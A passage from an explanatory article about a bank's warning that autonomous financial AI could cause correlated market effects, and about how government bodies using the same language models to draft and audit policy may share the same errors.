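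Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's view that such effects could arise even if every system did what its owner intended. A firm's own tests therefore can't rule them out. The danger is still mostly in the future. In an October survey, 80 per cent of financial firms that answered in full used AI agents to support decisions under human control, but only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. The Bank considers the use of agents in the most important functions limited.

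The warning applies only partly to government. Banks that sell the same shares at the same moment push the price down and force each other to sell more, whereas two councils that misjudge the same flood don't make the flood itself worse. But government bodies can still make the same misjudgement, and so can the people who are supposed to catch it. If a ministry drafts a policy with a language model and its auditor checks the draft with the same model, the auditor may miss the same errors.

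Marsh adds that officials who put similar questions to similar chatbots may take the matching answers for a consensus, and that no one could detect this without comparing answers across offices. Using a different company's model for the second opinion would help, but perhaps not much, since language models learn from much the same material as one another, as the AI weather models do. An agency that wants an independent check may need one that doesn't rely on a language model, such as a statistical model or a person who hasn't seen the chatbot's answer.
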